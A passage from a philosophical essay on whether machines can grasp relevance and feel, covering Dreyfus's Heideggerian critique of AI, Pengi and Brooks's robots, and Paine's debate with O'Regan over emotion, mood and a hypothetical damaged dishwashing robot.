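Dreyfus began using Heidegger against artificial intelligence in the 1960s. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, expected that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a machine common sense. Dreyfus thought the hard part was knowing which facts mattered at a given moment. For example, when something changes, a program has to work out which stored facts to revise and which to leave alone, which is one version of the "frame problem". Minsky proposed giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that listed the facts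 normally relevant there. But a program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. If it needed another description for that, it would need a further one to select that description, and so on without end.

The regress has the same weak point as Ryle's, since recognising a situation can be a mechanical step. A language model asked what to take to a child's party will suggest a present without first working out that the height of the ceiling doesn't matter. Such models count against the idea that only a creature with needs can pick out what is relevant, though Dreyfus was right that a list of facts wouldn't be enough. The conscript can shoot even though his standard is borrowed, so models can likewise pick out what is relevant even if they borrow their sense of relevance from people who cared about parties and wrote about them.

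Dreyfus takes his positive account of how people manage from Merleau-Ponty. He calls the feedback between a skilled body and the world it perceives the "intentional arc". Suppose a newcomer to a city can't tell two junctions apart and takes the wrong turning. Next time she notices the bakery on the corner. After a year the streets look to her like ways to the station or the river. On this account, what she has learned lies in how the city now looks to her, not in a stored map, and how it looks prompts her to move the right way.

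Dreyfus thinks two kinds of machine came close to this but fell short. Brooks's robots relied on sensing the world rather than on an inner model, but they responded only to fixed features of it and learned nothing. Pengi, a program by Phil Agre and David Chapman, played a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. It represented roles instead of particular objects, so any block that came close enough would trigger a kick. Dreyfus admits that in one way Agre understood readiness-to-hand better than he himself had. But the programmers had decided in advance what could be relevant, and Pengi didn't learn either.

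The newcomer's progress describes fairly well how a neural network learns. Errors lead the network to draw finer distinctions, which lead to better responses, and nobody writes the facts down. But the newcomer keeps learning, while a robot often does most of its learning before it starts work, as the table-tennis robot did. Such robots' mastery is incomplete in this respect, but only in the way that any half-trained performer's is.

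### Paine on O'Regan and Heidegger

Paine finds that O'Regan's theory meets many of the conditions that Dreyfus draws from Heidegger. O'Regan's perceivers engage with a world and don't consult a picture of it. Their past dealings with things shape what they now see. Even his example of feeling at home involves something like readiness-to-hand, because it presents the kitchen as somewhere to get coffee.

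She also thinks that O'Regan avoids the frame problem, since his perceivers are already in a world that makes sense to them. That is true of people, but an engineer still has to get a robot into such a world. She argues that nobody could program everything a sheet of paper can mean to someone, such as something to write on, something to light a fire with or something that looks like snow, because the possibilities are infinite. But a program can cover possibilities without listing them. The modelling tracker's one formula covers steps of every size, and a language model can suggest uses for paper that nobody gave it.

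Paine considers O'Regan a better Heideggerian than Dreyfus in one respect. Dreyfus says that a person fully absorbed in an activity normally has no "I" in her experience. But Heidegger's carpenter hammers to fasten boards, fastens them to keep out the weather, and keeps out the weather for the sake of someone who will live there. The carpenter's own life is at issue in this work. O'Regan also gives the self a central place. He would call a chess computer conscious of the game if it knew it was playing chess and not dominoes, could remark on its opponent's expression, and understood that others expect it to want to win. As Paine explains O'Regan's view, a conscious perceiver is aware of things through its own interests, whereas a camera only points at them.

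Paine thinks O'Regan then leaves out what interests require. In his 2011 book, O'Regan treats emotions as additions to experience, made up of bodily changes, such as a faster heartbeat, together with higher-order awareness and a social interpretation of those changes. Paine replies that a being can take an interest in the world only if it has an emotional nature. A footballer about to score doesn't notice the individual faces in the crowd because they don't matter to him then. Heidegger held that mood comes before thought and choice and makes it possible to direct oneself towards anything. To a frightened man walking home, the street already looks threatening, rather than looking neutral until he adds fear to it. On this view, O'Regan's self can't function without emotion.

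### Why O'Regan won't explain feel by emotion

O'Regan thinks that explaining feel as a by-product of brain systems for drives, emotion or arousal repeats the vitalists' mistake. Even if a chemical marked some brain states as emotionally charged, one could still ask why a state marked this way should feel like anything.

O'Regan's account of presence gives him a further reason to rank emotions below sensations. He says the states of internal organs don't change with movement the way sensory input does, and aren't wired to interrupt thought the way the senses are. Fear is an awkward case because it can take over a person's mind completely. In his 2011 book, O'Regan granted this but held that fear seizes attention in a slightly different way, because it requires a cognitive and probably a social interpretation. Paine cites Joseph LeDoux's research as evidence that fear can occur without any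 cognitive input.

Paine claims that emotion gives the self its interests, and O'Regan himself makes a self necessary for feel. He has a good argument against the view that emotion generates feel, but Paine doesn't hold that view. He can't dismiss emotion on the ground that it doesn't generate feel, because he doesn't think that access or the self generates it either.

O'Regan could try to add emotion to the dishwashing robot. Suppose a knife in the sink cuts one of its cables. For the next ten minutes, it moves its arms at half speed, and a touch of 1 newton interrupts it instead of the usual 5. It checks the water for metal and stops commenting on the television. This state changes what the robot picks out wherever it turns and isn't directed at any one object, much as Heidegger says of mood. Engineers could build it, and O'Regan could include it in his account of the self without changing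 the rest of his argument.

Paine might well object that the robot still doesn't care about its cable. If caring has to be felt, she is saying that a robot must already feel something before it can feel the softness of a sponge. That may be true, and a phenomenologist who wants to describe experience needn't mind that it leaves feel unexplained. But it gives us no way to tell whether a particular robot cares. If caring doesn't have to be felt, the robot may have the beginnings of it, and emotion is another capacity to build into it.

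More specifically, Stuart argues that a machine could have experience only if it had a nervous system and "a richly affective musculature", and developed, through repetition, a memory for touch and movement and an ability to imagine movements to come. Robots can already store patterns of movement and predict how they will continue. It is less clear that they could have muscles that express emotion. The dishwashing robot's slow, cautious arms resemble the tense shoulders of a nervous person, but the person can feel the tension and try to relax. The robot could detect the strain in its motors and reduce it, but it is unclear whether it would feel any relief.
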